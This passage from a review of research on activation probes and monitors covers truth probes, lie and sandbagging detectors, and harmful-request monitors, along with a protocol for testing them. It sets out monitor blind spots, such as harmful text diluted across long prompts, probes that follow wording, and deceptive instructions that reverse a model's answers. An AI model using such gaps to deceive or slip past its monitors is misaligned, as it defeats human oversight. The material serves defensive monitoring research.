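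The fall after translation calls for particular caution, because the experiments described earlier found that models share much of their representation of meaning across languages. Translation errors could explain the fall, but the models' knowledge could also be harder to retrieve in French than in English.

Retraining a probe on reworded text shows whether it can still decode truth, but not whether the same direction represents it. The drop that Haller and colleagues measured therefore doesn't support either explanation of failed transfer. It suggests a third possibility, that the model represents truth more weakly when the text is unusual.

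### Why negation reverses some truth probes

Probes trained on plain statements often fail on negated ones, but retrained probes do well on them. Haller and colleagues infer that the fault lies in the original probes and not in the representation. Retraining alone doesn't establish this, because retrained probes would also do well if the model encoded truth separately for plain and negated statements.

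Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, come closer to an answer by testing every layer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The negated statements form a conflict split, because a probe that only detects whether a city and a country belong together will get all the plain statements right and all the negated ones wrong.

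In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes at layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7 and equal at layer 12. In the middle layers, the direction that doesn't reverse dominated.

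Why a probe fails can therefore depend on the layer. In the early layers, the model probably hasn't yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence, so there is little general code for truth for a probe to find. By the middle layers, a general code exists, and even a probe trained only on plain statements finds it. A researcher who tested only layer 7 might wrongly conclude that the model never develops one.

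### How far one truth direction reaches

In the middle and later layers, truth directions can be quite general. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on statements about cities, including negated ones and ones that combine two facts. The average AUROC was 0.96 at layer 25. This is among the best evidence for a shared representation of truth, because sums and statements about cities have almost no words in common, so shared vocabulary can't explain the result.

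Ying and colleagues found a similar breadth in Llama 3.3 70B, where probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. For example, a probe trained on facts about the world could identify correct statements about *The Lord of the Rings*.

Truth probes generalize less well to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements. The hidden states therefore contained information about truth that the first probe missed. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model judges two-city lists by comparing two facts, without counting, so the two tasks may involve different representations. But they didn't train a probe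 on both tasks and test it on a third, so the probes may have relied on an easier cue than truth.

Even a probe trained on sums with three operations did poorly on them, with an AUROC of 0.59 in one version of the test. The most likely reason is that the model hadn't computed the answer by the end of the sum. That would explain the failure without separate codes or a misleading cue.

Instructions also affect the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement, the new direction was nearly at right angles to the old one in many layers. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, so the change probably came from asking the model to judge the statement rather than just read it. The researchers compared directions using ordinary cosines, which can understate how much two probes agree. However, some probes trained without the question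 also lost a lot of accuracy when it was added, which is evidence that the model represents truth at least partly differently in the two cases.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to answer truthfully or deceptively. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict its answer under either instruction, and Long and colleagues argue that the model keeps the facts and changes only its choice of answer, late in the computation. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction and used the answer the model had to give as the label, so the probes could be detecting either the truth or the answer, as in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals.

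Their transfer tests are better evidence about whether probes depend on wording. Probes trained on plain and negated statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on more varied claims. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary probe was unstable across layers on these new statements, while a probe designed to separate truth from negation was more stable. Both probes read the same hidden states, so the ordinary probe's instability fits the explanation that it had learned an easier cue.

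### Lies that truth probes miss

Ying and colleagues propose a "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", in which general and specific truth directions coexist. They also erased the information that predicts one kind of truth and retrained probes on the others. Each probe still worked on the kind it was trained on, but transferred to some of the remaining kinds and failed completely on others. This is further evidence for directions that only some kinds of truth share.

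One failure of Ying and colleagues' probes depends on what counts as a lie. They asked models to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Because the labels reverse the truth of each statement, the low score is unsurprising and isn't evidence that the model represents truth separately in this setting.

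The probes' failure on sycophantic lies, described earlier, is better evidence for separate codes. Each example was paired with one that had the same question and user description, and differed only in which answer the user preferred and which the model gave. Ying and colleagues then compared chat models with their base versions. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The probes' training statements were of the same kind in both cases, so narrow training data alone can't explain the difference. Chat training seems to have moved the model's code for sycophantic lies further from its code for other falsehoods.

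## How should probes and monitors be built and tested in light of this?

Probes generalize better when their training examples cover the situations where they will be used and when wording doesn't predict the label. Builders can also change which token positions a probe reads, ask the model to classify the input first, or limit the directions the probe can use. Each of these changes has helped in some models and tasks, but probes still need to be tested on new wording.

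### Choosing the training examples

Changing only the training examples greatly improved Kale and Vishwanath's injection probes. The number of kinds of example a probe needs depends on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied three concepts in Gemma 3 27B: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of example. For instance, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason or by contradicting a document the user supplied.

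For all three concepts, 7 to 11 generated examples of one kind typically gave a probe half of its possible improvement on that kind. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others:

| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated examples | AUROC on other kinds, real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 0.80 | 0.59 |

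Before a monitor goes into use, its builder can test whether training on one kind of example transfers to the others. If it does, adding more kinds gains little; otherwise, the training set needs every kind. Transfer was worse between real examples than between generated ones, so a builder who has only generated examples should expect the monitor to score lower in use than in testing.

The positive and negative examples should also be as alike as possible. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two versions of each, one expressing ambition and one not. One pair was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". GPT-4o labelled both versions using a separate prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. A probe that saw only the embedding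 of the final token was right about half the time, so that token didn't predict the label. Words such as "aim" and "million" might still predict it, because sentences with the same structure can use different words.

A probe's accuracy also depends on who wrote the text. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect lies in responses written by people or other models. In all models with more than 1 billion parameters, the probes caught 90% of lies in similar responses while flagging fewer than 3% of truthful ones. False alarms rose sharply on responses that the monitored model had written itself. At high detection rates, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged more than half of its truthful responses.

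The opposite mismatch caused nearly as many false alarms in the 70-billion-parameter model, when probes trained on the model's own responses were applied to text by others. The training text should therefore come from the same source as the text the monitor will read. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden states may be different when it lies than when it reads someone else's lie. But the model's own responses were also longer, so a difference in style may have caused the false alarms instead.

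Changing the dataset had a similar effect. Probes trained on another collection of lies transferred fairly well in Llama models, but in Qwen models they flagged over 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies.

### Reading more than the last token

The harmful part of a long prompt can be far from its last token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

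The simplest way to use every position is to score each one and average the scores:

score = (1/n) Σ w·hᵢ

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. A 100-token prompt containing the passage averages 4.5, so the probe flags it, but a 1,000-token prompt containing the same passage averages −0.45, so the probe misses it.

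Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring short window avoids dilution, but false alarms become more likely as the number of windows grows. If one harmless window in a million scored above the threshold, and windows were independent, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would cause a false alarm 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues compromised with a probe that learns how much weight to give each position, computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average.

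| How the probe combines positions | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all positions | 99% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Learned weights, whole prompt | 88% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest moving average | 2% | 14% | 75% |
| Learned weights, best ten-token window | 3% | 1% | 11% |

The probes with learned weights also contain a small nonlinear network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of combining positions. Training the second probe on long prompts cut its miss rate to 1% but took 22 times as much compute. No probe was best on every test, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need varied training data as well as a better design to generalize broadly.

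Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, seem to contradict this, since their probes on raw hidden states did worse when they combined positions than when they read only the last token. But their passages were much shorter, and they combined the hidden states before scoring them. They took the highest value of each entry across tokens, so the resulting vector mixes values from different tokens and may not resemble any real hidden state. The same operation helped with sparse autoencoder features, where each entry measures one feature.

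The choice of token positions can reverse the apparent effect of a change in format. *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, tested probes for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on a small Llama model. Rewriting the responses in a fixed template raised AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 when the probe averaged over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 when the probe averaged over the last four tokens. The template also removed the model's reasoning, so format may not be the only cause. Anyone who publishes a probe's score should say which positions it read. For a property of a single word, the word's last token is usually the best position to read.

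### Asking the model to classify the input

In prompted probing, the monitor adds an instruction such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and reads the hidden state at the end of the instruction. Tillman and Mossing suggest that this makes the model gather relevant information from earlier tokens into that position.

The researchers tested the method on a version of GPT-4o, with probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and film review sentiment. Prompted probes generally needed the fewest training examples, and their advantage over ordinary probes was largest when examples were scarce. The researchers also trained harassment and violence probes on English and tested them on other languages. Among probes with the same accuracy on English, prompted ones did at least as well as ordinary ones on the other languages.

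David and Fomin tested which part of the instruction helps, using collections of requests that the probe hadn't seen in training. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over nine collections:

| Text added after the request | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 31% |
| Read the message carefully | 0.893 | 22% |
| Classify it as A or B | 0.934 | 22% |
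| Classify it as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 51% |

Asking for a classification improved the ranking even when the labels were meaningless. Naming the real classes hardly changed AUROC but more than doubled the share of harmful requests caught at the strict threshold, a difference that a builder comparing only AUROC would have missed. David and Fomin caution that results at such a strict threshold are noisy, although the advantage of naming the classes appeared in all nine collections.

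Naming the real classes raised AUROC by 3.2 points in Gemma but only 0.6 in Qwen, where AUROC was already high. In Gemma, even an irrelevant sentence about the ocean raised it by 1.3 points, so part of the gain comes from reading the hidden state at a later position. The classification instruction also helped most of the probes that combine many positions.

Prompted probing takes more compute than reading hidden states the model has already computed. Tillman and Mossing had to run the model again on a reformatted conversation. David and Fomin reused the model's stored computations for the request, added 29 tokens, and removed those tokens before the model answered.

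The instruction can also change the direction a probe needs, as Poulis and colleagues found for truth, so builders should train a probe with the same instruction the monitor will use.

### Limiting the directions a probe can use

If a probe relies on an easier cue, removing the directions that carry the cue should make the probe generalize better. In the earlier toy model, a probe that can't read the count of violent words has to use the code for harm, which also works for questions.

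In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars applied this idea to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-played deception and found the 100 directions along which the hidden states varied most. A language model read the examples at both ends of each direction, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to hold in other settings. The researchers kept the 19 highest-rated directions and trained a new probe on those alone.

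| Test | All directions | 19 selected directions | Directions selected with labels from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

A builder who has no labels from the new setting can't use the method in the last column. But the probes in that column still learned their weights from role-playing alone, so the hidden states contained directions that worked in both settings. The original probe relied on different directions, which supports the explanation that it failed because it learned an easier cue.

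The 19 directions closed 78% of the gap between the first and last columns for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset, and they didn't test whether the model uses the selected directions. Their method is promising when new examples are hard to collect, but the evidence for improving the training data is stronger.

### A test protocol

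Because an ordinary held-out test isn't enough, builders can add five more:

| Test | Comparison | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | The probe and a classifier that sees only the text | The hidden states may add nothing |
| Conflict pairs | Harmless requests that sound alarming and harmful ones that don't | The probe follows the wording |
| New forms | Phrasings, languages and scripts left out of training | The probe doesn't carry over to them |
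| New token splits | The same text, split differently | The decision depends on tokenization |
| Intervention | The model's behaviour before and after a change to the hidden state | The model may not use what the probe reads |

For the text-only baseline, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) calculates what the hidden states add:

added accuracy = probe accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

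Probes can be compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common label and with baselines that use only the text. How much hidden states add beyond the text depends on the property. For sycophancy in Gemma, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a word-count classifier came within 0.01–0.03 of the probe's AUROC. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports scores of 0.83 for word counts and 0.97 for a method that uses hidden states, which can handle phrases such as "not bad". Beating word counts is necessary but, as noted earlier, not sufficient.

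Conflict pairs should include harmless requests with alarming words, to reveal false alarms, and harmful requests without such words, to reveal misses. For probes that judge replies, both items in a pair can have the same user message and differ only in the reply, as in most of Checkervarty's test pairs. A probe that recognises only the topic does no better than chance on these pairs. The cleaned requests of Wang and colleagues are another useful example, but someone should check that each edited request still makes sense.

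A builder can test how well a probe or monitor handles new forms by leaving one phrasing, language or script out of training at a time and then testing on it. Tillman and Mossing combined all languages other than English, which could hide a failure in one of them. Serbian is useful for testing scripts because it is written in two alphabets.

To test whether a probe is sensitive to how text is split into tokens, the builder can split each test request in several ways and count how often the probe's decision changes. The builder should report the results separately for each language, and separately for single-token and multi-token words.

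The test examples shouldn't influence the choice of layer, threshold or positions. *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer using only the training data, since picking the layer with the best test score would exaggerate the probe's accuracy. Probe results should include both AUROC and the errors at the threshold the monitor will use.

Only causal claims require an intervention. The builders of a monitor that flags violent text don't have to show that the model uses the direction the monitor reads. If they claim that the direction drives the model's behaviour, they need to change the activations along it and measure the effect.

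Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, show that a probe's score and the model's next token can depend on largely different features. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the next token. The average score fell from 103 to 41, and the next token never changed. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time but left the score almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. The test covered only one token, so it doesn't rule out effects on longer answers.

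### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose that a monitor reads 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Of the 9,900 harmless ones, 198 use alarming words and 9,702 are ordinary. The probe catches 91 of the harmful requests and flags 0.7% of the ordinary ones, which are about the rates that Kramár and colleagues measured for their chosen probe on short prompts. The remaining false alarms depend on how it handles the 198:

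| False-alarm rate on the 198 requests | False alarms among them | All false alarms | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7%, as for ordinary requests | 1 | 69 | 57% |
| 6.7% | 13 | 81 | 53% |
| 40% | 79 | 147 | 38% |
| 80% | 158 | 226 | 29% |

The second row uses the same Gemini probe's false-alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The last two use the lowest and highest rates that Wang and colleagues found for harmless requests with alarming words. A builder whose test set contains no such requests would expect the first row's result whatever the true rate is. If the true rate is 40%, the builder would expect 69 false alarms and get 147.

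It is better to deliberately collect several hundred harmless requests that contain alarming words than to rely on a random sample of harmless requests. Their false-alarm rate can then be measured separately and weighted by how common they are in real use. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them, and a 40% false-alarm rate measured on 20 requests has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The overall false-alarm rate would also look low, at 1.5%.

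The threshold depends on how harmful each type of error is. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of those on harmless requests that resemble attacks. This weighting makes sense for a general chatbot, where few people ask about security. A company whose customers are security engineers would need different weights.

### When a surface-bound detector is good enough

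A monitor for a property of surface form, such as a particular code name, file format or script, does not need an abstract representation. A detector that relies on surface form can also be adequate when new text closely resembles the training text and mistakes do little harm. For sycophancy in Gemma, a word-count classifier did almost as well as the probe, and it can run without access to the model's hidden states.

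A probe can also serve as the first stage of a larger system. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large. But if the probe gives a very low score to a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, the request never reaches the language model, which therefore can't correct the mistake.

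A monitor needs an abstract detector when the same words are common in both harmful and harmless requests, or when it has to work in phrasings and languages that its builders couldn't collect. Detecting deception also requires more than the text, because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive. "I don't know the answer," for example, is a lie only if the model does know it. A probe of the model's activations might detect the lie, but only if its direction also works for kinds of lies that were missing from its training data.
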